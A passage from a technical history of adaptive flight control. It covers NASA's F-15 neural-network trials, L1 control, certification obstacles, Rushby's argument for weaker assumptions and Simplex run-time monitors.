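NASA then tested a learning network on a piloted aircraft, a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small extra surfaces ahead of the wing). NASA planned for the first-generation network to map the aerodynamic changes caused by a simulated failure and pass them to the flight controls. In the 2003 flights, however, the network's output went only to recording instruments, so engineers could study it without it affecting the aircraft.

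The second generation, which flew in 2006, closed the loop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it worked:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into the desired response.
2. The controller compared the desired and actual responses, and ordinary feedback added a correction for the error.
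3. The network added a further correction of its own.
4. The controller used a simple model of the undamaged aircraft, x′ = Ax + Bu, to find the surface movements u that should produce the resulting acceleration x′_c:

$$u = B^{-1}(x'_c - Ax)$$

After damage, the real A and B differ from those in the model, so the aircraft does not respond as commanded. The network had to compensate for this mismatch. It was simple by today's standards, and for each axis it multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added the results, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Changing a weight had the same effect as changing a gain or adding a new connection, such as one from roll to pitch.

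The update rule resembled that of the one-parameter controller from the 1960s, with a leak to limit drift. In that controller's notation, it was roughly

$$k' = g(ex - \lambda|e|k)$$

Unlike the leak in sigma-modification, this leak, whose strength is λ, grows with the error and stops when the error is zero, so the controller does not lose a correct gain during quiet flight. The controller updated its weights 80 times a second.

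### How NASA limited the network

The network ran on a single research processor without a backup. Its commands passed through redundant flight computers, where limits and safety monitors protected the aircraft. The monitors or the pilot could switch from the experimental mode back to the conventional control laws.

NASA also limited the learning itself. Each weight had a maximum size, which restricted how far the network could change the aircraft's behaviour. Dead zones prevented it from adapting to small errors, so that ordinary flying would rarely trigger learning. To set them, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no failure simulated, and made each dead zone 20% larger than the errors they observed.

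These precautions made the trials safer than a real emergency would have been. The F-15 was undamaged, so its conventional control laws still worked if the network failed. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a controller that directly adjusts its own gains may have no such backup in service, because the damage that makes adaptation necessary may also make the conventional controller unsafe.

### A frozen tail surface

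For the first main test, software froze the left stabilator, one of two horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitching effect and rolled the aircraft as well. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, the best category. Without a failure, both pilots rated precise tracking 2. With the stabilator frozen at or near its trim position, the setting for steady flight, they gave these ratings:

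| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report no consistent improvement from adaptation. The project had hoped to improve handling by a whole level, but most ratings without adaptation were already in Level 1, which left little room to improve. The ratings were this good partly because the pilots themselves had adapted. Pilot A struggled with a strong tendency to oscillate on his first attempt, but when he repeated the test later, he rated the same failure 3. Without realising it, the pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll.

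Adaptation did help in some cases. After one test, Pilot A said that the aircraft felt less sluggish and that he no longer noticed the coupling. His comments matched the measurements, which showed a faster pitch response and about 30% less unwanted roll near the frequency that mattered most.

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 reflect a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's response and keep the motion going. The engineers looked for the cause by putting the weights recorded at the end of each flight into a linear model. One weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch command, reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways but also made the roll response abnormal.

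In the model, changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.5, the limit the engineers had set, restored a normal roll response. The network did not make this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The engineers had added the dead zone to prevent harmful learning, but it also blocked this useful change. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to small errors.

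NASA later redesigned the controller to reduce these oscillations and make it more robust, and flight tests showed a significant improvement. This is a good argument for flight testing, but weaker evidence that the new design would handle an unexpected failure, because the engineers already knew which problem to fix.

### An aircraft made less stable

Adaptation worked better when the failure reduced the aircraft's stability. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of a bomber that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep angle without the necessary transfer of fuel. The change in stability was more than the bomber's control system could handle.

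On the F-15, the canards normally moved with the angle of attack in a way that left the aircraft neutrally stable. NASA's engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, which made the aircraft less stable. They increased the effect in steps and flew each step without adaptation before trying it with the network on. They then measured the phase margin:

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
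|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The network made almost no difference in the mildest case, but in the most severe case flown with adaptation it restored the phase margin to just over the 45 degrees that military designers commonly require. At that setting, a fall of about 18% in loop gain would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation, compared with about 44% with it. This is the clearest benefit in the F-15 results, though the fixed controller used for comparison was designed for the undamaged aircraft, and one designed to tolerate a wider range of stability might have done better.

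The measurements also depend on an approximation, because stability margins describe a controller with constant gains, but the network's weights kept changing. Bosworth fixed the weights at their average values during the measurement, a choice he in effect calls "somewhat arbitrary". He checked that the approximation was reasonable by comparing weights from several moments.

The weights did not settle after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a series of increasingly rapid stick movements, the network raised the loop gain further. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against excessive gain shrank and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. The network reduced the tracking error but did not measure the stability margin, so it would react to a shrinking margin only after oscillations began, as the X-15's gain changer had. Bosworth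 suggested including the margin in the adaptation, or letting the damaged aircraft follow a less demanding reference model.

### Fewer parameters and faster adaptation

One response to these problems was to have the adaptive part learn fewer parameters. Around 2011, NASA tested three versions of model-reference adaptive control on a full-size F/A-18, each added to the same fixed controller. The simplest adjusted one parameter in pitch and one in roll. The second used a more elaborate update rule, and the third added another parameter for each axis. The simulated failures included reduced damping, a frozen stabilator, and roll commands that also pitched the aircraft.

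With the last of these failures, handling improved from Level 2 with the fixed controller to Level 1 with the most complex adaptive one. Performance generally improved with complexity, so a designer who chose the simplest version to make verification easier, and so reduce logic doubt, had to give up some of the protection against epistemic doubt.

Wilkinson and colleagues explain that a controller that adapts quickly may respond violently or become unstable, while one that adapts slowly may act too late. L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed, addresses this by separating how fast the controller learns from how fast its commands change. It estimates the aircraft's departure from the desired behaviour very quickly, but filters rapid changes out of the correction.

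A simplified version shows what the filter does. Let σ stand for everything that makes the roll rate x depart from the desired behaviour x′ = −mx when there is no pilot command:

$$x' = -mx + u + \sigma$$

The controller estimates σ and subtracts its filtered value. With a first-order filter that passes frequencies up to about ω, and an almost instantaneous estimate, the algebra gives

$$u = -\omega x - \omega m\int x\,dt$$

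This is an ordinary feedback controller with fixed gains. If the aircraft obeys x′ = ax + u, the loop is stable only when ω is greater than a, so the designer must know an upper limit for a. The original stability proof for the one-parameter controller required no such limit. Critics have objected that very fast adaptation makes L1 control resemble a fixed controller, but this may be an advantage for a certification engineer, because stability margins apply to fixed controllers. Practical L1 designs are more complicated and adapt at a finite speed, but their designers still need some knowledge of the aircraft to choose the filter.

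From about 2010, researchers flew L1 control on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted, 5.5% scale jet model of a transport aircraft. When software reduced the model's stability and damping, the pilot could still perform flying tasks with the controller on. Using a small model allowed tests that would have been too dangerous in an airliner. But a model scaled to reproduce an aircraft's motion responds faster than the aircraft by the square root of the size ratio, here about 4.3 times. The pilot and controller therefore had to react faster than they would in the full-size aircraft, so results for their interaction do not transfer directly.

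In 2015 the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested L1 control with pilots on board a Learjet owned by Calspan. The Learjet's computers could make it handle like a different or damaged aircraft, and a safety pilot could take over with the normal controls. The L1 controller improved handling under several simulated failures. These trials partly answered the objection that remote pilots don't feel an aircraft's motion, but the engineers still chose the failures, and the Learjet itself was undamaged.

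### Why the results did not lead to certification

A manufacturer with promising flight results would still have needed to show an authority how to judge them. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, divided the DO-178B guidance into 25 topics and considered six harder for adaptive software: requirements, performance targets, the verification plan, test cases, the certification plan, and development records. Some developers told him that existing methods could satisfy all of them. He agreed that developers could write the documents, but with no earlier approval for comparison, neither they nor the FAA could tell whether the documents were adequate.

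Stability margins were one obstacle. Jacklin argued that ordinary gain and phase margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing, although engineers can calculate them for a single moment, as Bosworth did. A Lyapunov proof, like the argument with V for the one-parameter controller, may show that the errors eventually shrink without showing how soon, and a correct gain is useless on a damaged aircraft if the controller finds it too late. The proof also needs a model that includes the damage. Both problems limit what an authority can conclude from the proof, even if it is correct.

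**Requirements** were another difficulty. Engineers can specify how a fixed controller should behave across a known range of flight conditions, but damage takes too many forms to list. They also cannot always specify the correct result of learning. Jacklin gives the example of two sensors on a wing that measure the same acceleration. If both read 1, weights of 1 and 0 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 5 and −4. A tester who sees only the output cannot tell the two pairs of weights apart. If the second sensor then fails and reads 0, the weights of 1 and 0 still give 1, but the weights of 5 and −4 give 5.

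The third difficulty was test **coverage**. The F-15 network's update rule is only a few lines of code, so a short flight can run every line and still reach very few of the possible combinations of weights. Dividing the range of each of the network's 23 weights into ten steps would give 10²³ combinations, before counting different speeds, altitudes or kinds of damage. Testers had no agreed measure of how many of these they had to try.

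Simulation can reduce the problem. Jacklin describes a NASA tool that searches for instability by changing the simulated conditions in the direction that weakens stability fastest. The tool finds dangerous cases in fewer runs than random sampling, but finding none does not prove that none exist. It also cannot test effects that the simulation leaves out, such as the lag in the Rohrs counterexample.

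Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, traced these difficulties to the certification requirement that behaviour be fully specified in advance. They classified adaptive and intelligent algorithms and looked for certification gaps in each class, because different kinds of learning raise different problems.

Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 and examined one type of flight controller in detail. They proposed two definite safety requirements that an authority could check. The controller must keep its adjustable parameters within ranges already shown to give stability and control, and its error must converge to nearly zero. The first requirement amounts to projection, and the ranges are just as hard to choose. The second can be met only if the surviving control surfaces are powerful enough to reduce the error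 that far.

### Evidence about rare failures

The trials are good evidence that adaptation can help after some of the failures engineers selected. They also exposed faults quickly, since a pilot-induced oscillation appeared in two of the six F-15 formation tests with adaptation. They could not measure how often an adaptive controller would cause an accident in ordinary service.

That rate matters because an adaptive controller can also harm a healthy aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in ten million suffers damage that adaptation could help with, and that adaptation saves half of those aircraft, preventing one accident per 20 million flights. If the controller is active on every flight and causes accidents more often than that, it makes flying more dangerous. Trials can help estimate the share of damaged aircraft that adaptation saves, though only for the kinds of damage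 they simulate. An accident rate of one in 20 million flights is far too low for trials to measure.

Designers could leave adaptation off until the aircraft is damaged, but they would then have to rely on whatever turns it on. Rushby expects authorities to worry more about this switch than about the adaptive mode itself. He cites American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that suffered an upset in May 1997. A protection system treated the real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset a data bus, so the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover. A pilot could operate the switch instead, and Jacklin thought this might allow certification at a less demanding level. But the pilot would then have to recognise the damage in time.

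Adaptive control did enter service in a guided bomb, where the consequences of failure were different. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing used it in production of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, but that no commercial aircraft used the kind of adaptive controller they studied. Nguyen (2018) confirmed in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that nobody had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace. He listed the same main gaps that Jacklin had ten years earlier, including design requirements, stability analysis and a certification plan. No flight controller that learns in flight appears to have received civil certification since.

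## 2008 to 2016: the argument that resilience should shift the balance

NASA's work on damaged aircraft included research into how an authority might approve adaptive controllers. In January 2008 Rushby began a three-year project on safety cases for adaptive systems, within the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control programme. By 2016 he had developed his argument about resilience and said where he thought it would no longer hold.

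### Certifying for the unexpected

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, starts from a practical difficulty with software that guards against accidents in which pilots lose control. These accidents and the events that lead up to them are rare, so the software may do nothing for years. It must then work the first time the crew needs it, and not cause trouble in the meantime.

Rushby thought adaptive control was the extreme case of a wider trend he called "delayed binding", which meant settling the final form of flight software later. Some aircraft software got its final settings only when technicians loaded it, some computers reassigned their tasks after a fault, and suppliers reused components written for other systems.

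He also doubted that the written rules fully explained aviation's good record. The faults in the A340's fuel computers and the Malaysia Airlines 777's inertial unit had got through rigorous assurance. He suggested that perhaps the record depended partly on cautious engineers and a strong safety culture, and that outsourcing, bought-in components and complacency were weakening both. He proposed that developers write an explicit safety case that states its assumptions, and that some of the checking take place in flight, because adaptive systems do some of their designing there.

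### The argument of 2013

Rushby stated the argument about resilience itself very briefly, on a slide marked as an aside, in several talks in 2013. Rushby claimed that resilience "is about favoring weaker assumptions" and called it the way of the future. Together with what he wrote elsewhere about the two doubts, the argument has six steps:

1. A safety conclusion depends on assumptions about the system and the world.
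2. Weaker assumptions are less likely to be false.
3. A design that is safe under weaker assumptions is usually more complex.
4. Complexity adds logic doubt.
5. Automated proof can remove logic doubt, but nothing comparable removes epistemic doubt.
6. Designers should therefore prefer the more complex design with the weaker assumptions.

His example, Byzantine fault tolerance, is a static design. The argument is about what designers assume and applies whether or not the system learns. Adaptive control appears only in the last line of one version of the slide, as something that logic doubt had kept out of service. An engineer could accept all six steps and still reject adaptive controllers, on the grounds that they do not weaken the assumptions or that current proof methods cannot verify them.

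The first step is hard to dispute. The others need more care.

### When a new assumption really is weaker

The second step is a matter of logic if the old assumption implies the new one, as in Powell's comparison of fault assumptions. But designers have to check that it does, and one way is to ask whether the new design is safe in every situation where the old one was.

The car stops within 55 metres from 100 km/h if the road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s². Its designers also want it to be safe on wet roads, where they can count on only 5 m/s². They add a device that estimates the grip and consider two ways of using it.

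In the first design, the car limits its speed to 80 km/h when the estimate is low. From that speed it stops in 53.8 metres on the wet road. If the device mistakes a dry road for a wet one, the car travels more slowly than it needs to, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the car is no less safe than the original. The new design is therefore safe wherever the old one was, and on some wet roads as well, so its assumption is weaker.

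The second design also limits the speed, and it brakes no harder than the estimated grip allows, to prevent skidding. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h on a dry road and a splash of water makes the device underestimate the grip just as the driver brakes. The car slows at only 5 m/s² and needs nearly 83 metres to stop, whereas the original design would have needed 54. The second design replaces an assumption about roads with one about a sensor. Neither assumption implies the other, so only evidence about roads and sensors can show which is more likely to be false.

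Adaptive flight control tends to resemble the second design. In the Rohrs counterexample, a fixed controller stayed stable despite unmodeled actuator lag, while the adaptive one did not. *Bio Inspired Techniques to Support High Assurance Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, McKinley and colleagues, 2011) describes a more general problem. An adaptive system uses monitoring data to decide when and how to change itself, but the unexpected conditions that make adaptation necessary can also corrupt that data, which may lead the system to adapt wrongly.

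As a hypothetical example, suppose damage exceeds a fixed controller's margins on one flight in a million, and exceeds an adaptive controller's limits on only one in ten million. Suppose also that the adaptive controller needs accurate motion data, which the fixed one does not, and that those data are missing on one flight in 500,000. The adaptive design's assumptions then fail at least twice as often as the fixed design's.

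### Attackers choose which assumption fails

Rushby added that weaker assumptions are also good for security, because "the bad guys attack your assumptions". An assumption that is false once in a billion hours may be good enough against random failures. But an attacker can make an assumption false deliberately, and will look for whichever one is easiest to break, so its failure rate in ordinary service is a poor guide to the risk.

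Suppose a vehicle has five speed sensors. If its designers average the readings, an attacker who controls one sensor can move the result as far as the computer will accept. If they take the middle reading instead, the attacker needs to control at least three sensors to do this. If the three uncompromised sensors read 19.8, 20.0 and 20.3 metres per second, the middle value stays between 19.8 and 20.3 whatever the other two send, so the designers no longer have to assume that false readings can be recognised.

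They still have to assume that the attacker controls no more than two sensors. Engineers can often justify such a limit for random faults by keeping the parts independent, but an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all five sensors share can control them all. Byzantine fault tolerance has the same weakness because it also assumes a limit on the number of faults.

The security version therefore gives good support to weaker assumptions, but less to learning, because an attacker can also try to influence what the system learns. The one-parameter controller described earlier raises its gain k at the rate g(x + n)² when there is no command and the sensor adds a signal n to the true roll rate x. Suppose g is 1 and an attacker adds a ripple of size 0.1, too fast for the aircraft to follow. Then x stays close to zero and k rises by about 0.005 per second, going from 3 to 10 in about 23 minutes,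 though no single reading looks suspicious. The same ripple would make a fixed controller's commands slightly noisier but wouldn't change its gain. A dead zone larger than 0.1 would block this attack if the designers had thought to include one.

### How much complexity weaker assumptions need

The third step includes the word "usually" because sometimes no design works under the weaker assumption, however complex it is. For example, three computers cannot guarantee agreement when one has a Byzantine fault, and no brake controller can make a wet road grip like a dry one.

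The adaptive design may also be simpler to write down. Rushby observed in 2016 that a single adaptive law could cover an airliner's whole range of flight conditions. But authorities considered such laws too unpredictable, he noted, so manufacturers used as many as 30 separately certified laws, with complicated rules for moving smoothly between them.

He made a similar point about automation that replaces one of two pilots. He thought writing a script for every situation would be difficult and error-prone. The automation could instead compare what happens with what it predicted. If it asks the human pilot to lower the landing gear and the three green lights do not come on in a reasonable time, it might repeat the request, look for a fault, lower the gear itself or abandon the landing.

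This complicates the fourth step, because logic doubt depends more on how hard the behaviour is to analyse than on the length of the design. The update rule k′ = gex fits on one line, but engineers spent decades working out when it was safe. A schedule of 30 control laws is long and tedious, but they can check most of it one law at a time.

### Whether proof can handle an adaptive design

The fifth step is the most important because it is supposed to make the extra complexity manageable. Rushby had good reason for optimism about proof tools such as SMT solvers, which either find a case that satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or prove that none exists. He reported in 2009 that good solvers routinely handled hundreds of thousands of terms in a few seconds. In 2013 he acknowledged that the underlying problems are all at least NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly,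 and that many are undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

Rushby's own example avoided the difficult part of adaptive control. When he analysed a self-checking pair of controllers, he told the solver only that the control law gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The proof was therefore valid for any control law, which is ideal for studying redundancy, but it could not show that a particular law keeps an aircraft stable. To keep the example short, he also left out the controller's internal state, which in an adaptive controller includes the changing gain. In his 2008 talk, he had listed adaptive control as a harder case for these methods because it requires hybrid models, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

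Learning makes the mathematics nonlinear even when the aircraft's equations are linear. In the one-parameter controller, k and x both change, and the equations contain their product. An algorithm can in principle settle any question about sums and products of real numbers, but the time it needs can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. No algorithm can settle every question that also involves sine functions.

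A proof is still possible for one particular controller. Given the quantity V from the stability proof, a tool can instantly check that V never increases. Finding a suitable V is hard, and designers often choose the update rule to make it possible.

In slides on safety cases for adaptive systems, Rushby suggested another approach for a controller that adapts all the time: prove that it is safe for any values the learned parameters might take. Learning then affects performance and not safety. Suppose the roll rate obeys x′ = ax + u, that a is at most 2, and that the designers confine k to values between 3 and 10. With no command,

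$$x' = (a-k)\,x, \qquad a-k \le -1$$

so any disturbance dies away however k moves within its range. This proof is easy and it leaves almost no logic doubt. But a controller with k fixed at 3 would be equally safe. If every gain the controller can learn is safe, a designer could pick one of them and switch the learning off, so the learning has not weakened any safety assumption. To gain safety from learning, designers must allow gains that would be dangerous on some aircraft, and then prove that the controller settles on a suitable one in time. That is a much harder theorem.

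Unintended behaviour is also harder to trace in larger learned components. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a 2022 conference talk, explains that engineers normally trace such behaviour to an identifiable source, such as particular lines of code. In a trained network, it may come from the training data and appear only when the network receives an unfamiliar input. Proving that the network behaves correctly is difficult too, because a proof tool needs a precise statement of what the network should do, and nobody has a complete logical definition of, say, a pedestrian.

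Proof can increase epistemic doubt. In *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, Fisher (2023) warns that engineers sometimes simplify their model of the environment to suit their tools. For example, an engineer who leaves out an actuator lag so that the solver can finish removes logic doubt by making a stronger assumption, which is the opposite of what Rushby recommends.

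The other half of the fifth step is that nothing comparable removes epistemic doubt. This seems right, although engineers can reduce that doubt. *Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto on assurance cases, asks them to explore doubts about assumptions by searching for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. One proposed measure of success is the number of defeaters eliminated divided by the number considered. If reviewers think of 20 and eliminate 18, the score is 0.9. If they then think of 80 trivial ones and dismiss them all, it rises to 0.98. The score also takes no account of defeaters that nobody thought of. Rushby noted that the measure does not behave like a probability. In his SAFECOMP paper, he expected that it would be much harder to show that a list of hazards was complete than to show that the items on it were accurate.

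Proof tools help with epistemic doubt because a proof cannot be completed until every assumption it needs is listed. Rushby suggested that the tools might even work out the weakest assumption about a component's surroundings under which the component is safe. Engineers can also use the tools this way on simple designs, so this benefit is not a reason to prefer a complex one.

### A more cautious position in 2016

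By 2016 Rushby had argued that assurance depends on two fundamental assumptions. The first is that engineers can predict how a system will behave in the world, and the second is that with enough effort they can gain almost complete insight into that behaviour. He considered both credible only in highly constrained settings.

Traditional aircraft systems are such a setting. Engineers understand airflow over a wing extremely well, the devices are simple and fail in familiar ways, and the people involved are trained and disciplined. Authorities also impose constraints, such as requiring aircraft systems to be deterministic. Neither assumption holds for a self-driving car, because its vision system learned from data in ways engineers cannot easily inspect, and other road users are often unpredictable.

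Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when an aircraft loses data its designers relied on. In 2009 ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. It fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Rushby imagined a future autopilot that would offer to hold the aircraft level while the crew looked for the fault. It could estimate the airspeed from satellite positioning and recent data, and fall back on fixed settings for pitch and thrust. Even then, nobody could guarantee that the aircraft was safe without reliable airspeed data.

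He proposed that designers should still search for everything they might have overlooked, but that an authority could accept weaker evidence for the individual claims. For automated driving, he thought a plausible goal was to do at least as well as a human, which might mean more than 165,000 miles between crashes. He thought autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings were unlikely to match the assurance of today's constrained systems.

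This is a substantial change from the 2013 argument, in which weaker assumptions added only complexity, which proof could handle. By 2016, they could also reduce confidence in the safety claim or require a more modest one. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, a 2022 paper, similarly reports that assurance cases have worked for systems with clearly defined operating conditions and safety requirements, and with human operators to fall back on.

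### What others mean by resilience

Rushby's definition was one of several. Computer engineers had called systems "resilient" for about thirty years, mostly to mean fault-tolerant. In *Fault tolerance and resilience*, Strigini (2012) asks whether the word refers to one attribute or several. Technical communities have tended to use it for something more flexible than their own normal practice, so its meaning varies between communities.

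In 2008 Jean-Claude Laprie, a researcher on dependable computing at LAAS-CNRS, defined resilience as the persistence of dependability when facing changes. These changes could affect what the system does, its surroundings or its technology. *How Resilient is your computer system?* applies a similar idea to software updates, treating a system as resilient if its protection mechanisms are still appropriate after the update. Dacier, a security researcher, asked whether the standard taxonomy of dependability was itself resilient.

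A system can meet Rushby's definition of resilience, which describes a way of designing, without meeting Laprie's, which describes a result. Suppose a flight computer is designed to tolerate any behaviour by one of its four processors. The design rests on a weak fault assumption in Rushby's sense, but the computer may lose that protection if its manufacturer replaces all four processors with a new model that has a shared flaw. Its dependability would not survive the change, so it would not meet Laprie's definition.

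Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering, study how people and organisations cope with surprises. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition from this field, which describes resilience as a system's ability to adjust how it functions before, during or after disturbances so that it keeps working in "both expected and unexpected conditions".

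Campean and colleagues also separate robustness, which keeps performance close to normal despite disturbances, from adaptability, in which the system changes internally to recover. Rushby's weaker assumptions mainly provide robustness, because the designers prepare the response beforehand. Hollnagel and Woods focus more on what happens after preparation fails. The crew of United Flight 232 adapted in this sense when they steered with the engines.

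On this view, a simple machine with a skilled crew may be more resilient than a sophisticated controller that the crew does not understand. But Flight 447 also had a trained crew, so designers who rely on people to handle unexpected events are assuming that those people will be able to.

### The defence of simple designs

Rushby himself made one of the best arguments for simplicity. In a guest lecture at Berkeley, he said that fault tolerance adds complexity and that its mechanisms often become the leading cause of failures (Rushby, 2009). *Robustness Assurance for Systems at Scale* (Goodenough, 2011) describes how this happens in large networks. When automatic recovery designed for a small system is used in a large one, the recovery messages can overload the network and spread the failure. Goodenough recommends limiting how fast the parts try to recover.

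A defender of simple designs can object that complexity adds epistemic doubt as well as bugs. Rushby could reply that proof will find the bugs, but each new mechanism also has its own requirements, which may be wrong. It depends on its own sensors and timing, and pilots have to understand what it will do. A switch to a recovery mode, for example, needs a rule for when to operate, and proving that the software follows the rule does not show that the rule is right. A designer who tries to trade epistemic doubt for logic doubt may therefore end up with more of both.

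The defender can also point out that people can make a strong assumption true. Railways fence out cattle instead of building trains that can avoid them. Airlines train pilots, inspect aircraft and avoid the worst weather. These measures reduce epistemic doubt without making the control software more complex, and much of aviation's safety record depends on such measures.

Simple designs are also cheaper to check. *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*, a set of US Air Force slides, warns that the complexity of controls for unmanned aircraft is driving verification and validation costs up "exponentially". Money spent analysing a complicated controller is not available to check whether its requirements are right.

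These are good arguments, but they work best where somebody controls the surroundings. Nobody can fence every road or train every pedestrian, and an aircraft that has lost part of its wing is already outside the conditions its operators tried to maintain. A simple design may not help in such cases. MCAS was also a fairly simple function, and it still acted on false readings from its single sensor.

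The advantage that simple designs gain from experience also depends on the setting, because an old design has no useful record where nobody has used it. Rushby accepted that traditional standards are effective in conservative fields, because engineers can learn from earlier systems and put the lessons into the rules. He expected this to work less well in fields such as medical devices, where designs change faster than the standards.

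The argument for simplicity therefore holds for a conventional airliner in normal flight, where the surroundings are constrained and the operating record is long. It is much weaker for a car in city traffic, but even there it gives designers a reason to try simple ways of weakening an assumption, such as driving more slowly or comparing a second sensor, before they let the system learn.

### Assurance cases for resilience itself

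If resilience is a safety benefit, an authority will want evidence of it. But an assurance case lists the conditions under which its claim holds, and a resilient system is supposed to cope with conditions that nobody listed. Most attempts to deal with this problem involve narrowing the claim.

*Towards Assurance Cases for Resilient Control Systems* bases its argument on properties of the models engineers use to develop a controller and of the tools that process those models. Its case study covers one component, a speed estimator. A claim this small is manageable because engineers can specify which disturbances the component must tolerate and how much error they will accept. At the time, it was unclear how to combine arguments at different levels of detail into a case for a whole resilient system.

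Goodenough looks for mistaken assumptions. No one can guarantee that a component will always meet its specification, so he asks which violations are conceivable and treats each as a hazard. The designers then arrange the system so that even an unlikely violation does not lead to catastrophe. This turns some unexpected conditions into expected ones, but only those the reviewers can conceive of.

Bloomfield and Rushby had divided the residual doubt in an assurance case into three categories, covering the logic, the evidence, and steps that are valid but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues added a fourth, contextual doubt, which comes from conditions outside the developer's control. Recording this doubt makes it visible to an authority but does not reduce it.

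Campean and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had made significant progress on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, but had no similar approach to resilience that covered both the software and the physical machine. In their example, a family buys an autonomous car for the school run. The parents need to know that the car will cross a level crossing safely today and that it will get their child to school on time all year. Over that year, the car's sensors and mechanical parts will wear. Campean and colleagues say that learned components handle this kind of uncertainty less well than uncertainty about other traffic, and they propose a resilience model that engineers build during design and then keep updating from the car's operating data.

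## 2001 to 2026: simple monitors around complex controllers

A design can include an adaptive controller without relying on it for safety. The designers leave that controller unproven and add a simple component called a run-time monitor. The monitor watches the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup controller when the adaptive controller is about to put the aircraft in an unsafe state. The designers then have to prove only the monitor and the backup.

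Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the best-known case for this in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The Simplex architecture he described grew out of work on software upgrades. Many industrial and military operators kept outdated software because a bad upgrade could stop a plant or disable a weapon. Simplex let them try new software while keeping the old software ready as a backup.

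Sorting a list shows the idea. Suppose a system has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one, bubble sort, that is easy to prove correct. The system runs the fast program, checks its output, and uses bubble sort instead if the output is wrong or late. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand replaced that program.

Flight control is harder to monitor because nobody can check a single command this way. A large movement of a control surface may be right at one moment and fatal at another. A Simplex monitor therefore checks the aircraft's state and whether the backup controller could still recover from it.

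### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can bring the aircraft back without breaking a safety limit on the way. Take the roll example from earlier, x′ = ax + u, with a = 1. Suppose the control surfaces can supply any u between −1 and 1, and the safety claim is that the roll rate x stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The designers choose the backup u = −2x, which gives

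$$x' = x - 2x = -x$$

From any roll rate between −0.5 and 0.5, the backup needs at most full deflection and the roll rate decays to zero, so this whole range is the recoverable region.

The monitor cannot wait until x reaches 0.5, because it checks only at intervals. Between two checks, the worst thing the complex controller can do is to hold full deflection in the wrong direction. If the checks are T seconds apart, a roll rate of x can then grow to

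$$(x+1)e^{T} - 1$$

The monitor switches to the backup whenever this exceeds 0.5. If it checks every tenth of a second, it has to switch at a roll rate of 0.357, but if it checks every fiftieth of a second, it can wait until 0.470. A slower monitor therefore leaves the complex controller a smaller range of roll rates to operate in.

For an aircraft with several motions, engineers look for a quantity, like the V of the stability proofs, that always decreases while the backup is flying. They then choose the largest c for which every state with V ≤ c is within all the safety limits. The aircraft cannot leave this set of states while the backup is flying. The set is usually smaller than the true recoverable region, so the monitor will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

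This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the controller could be an adaptive law, a neural network or a program full of bugs. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Designers still have to ensure that the complex controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time.

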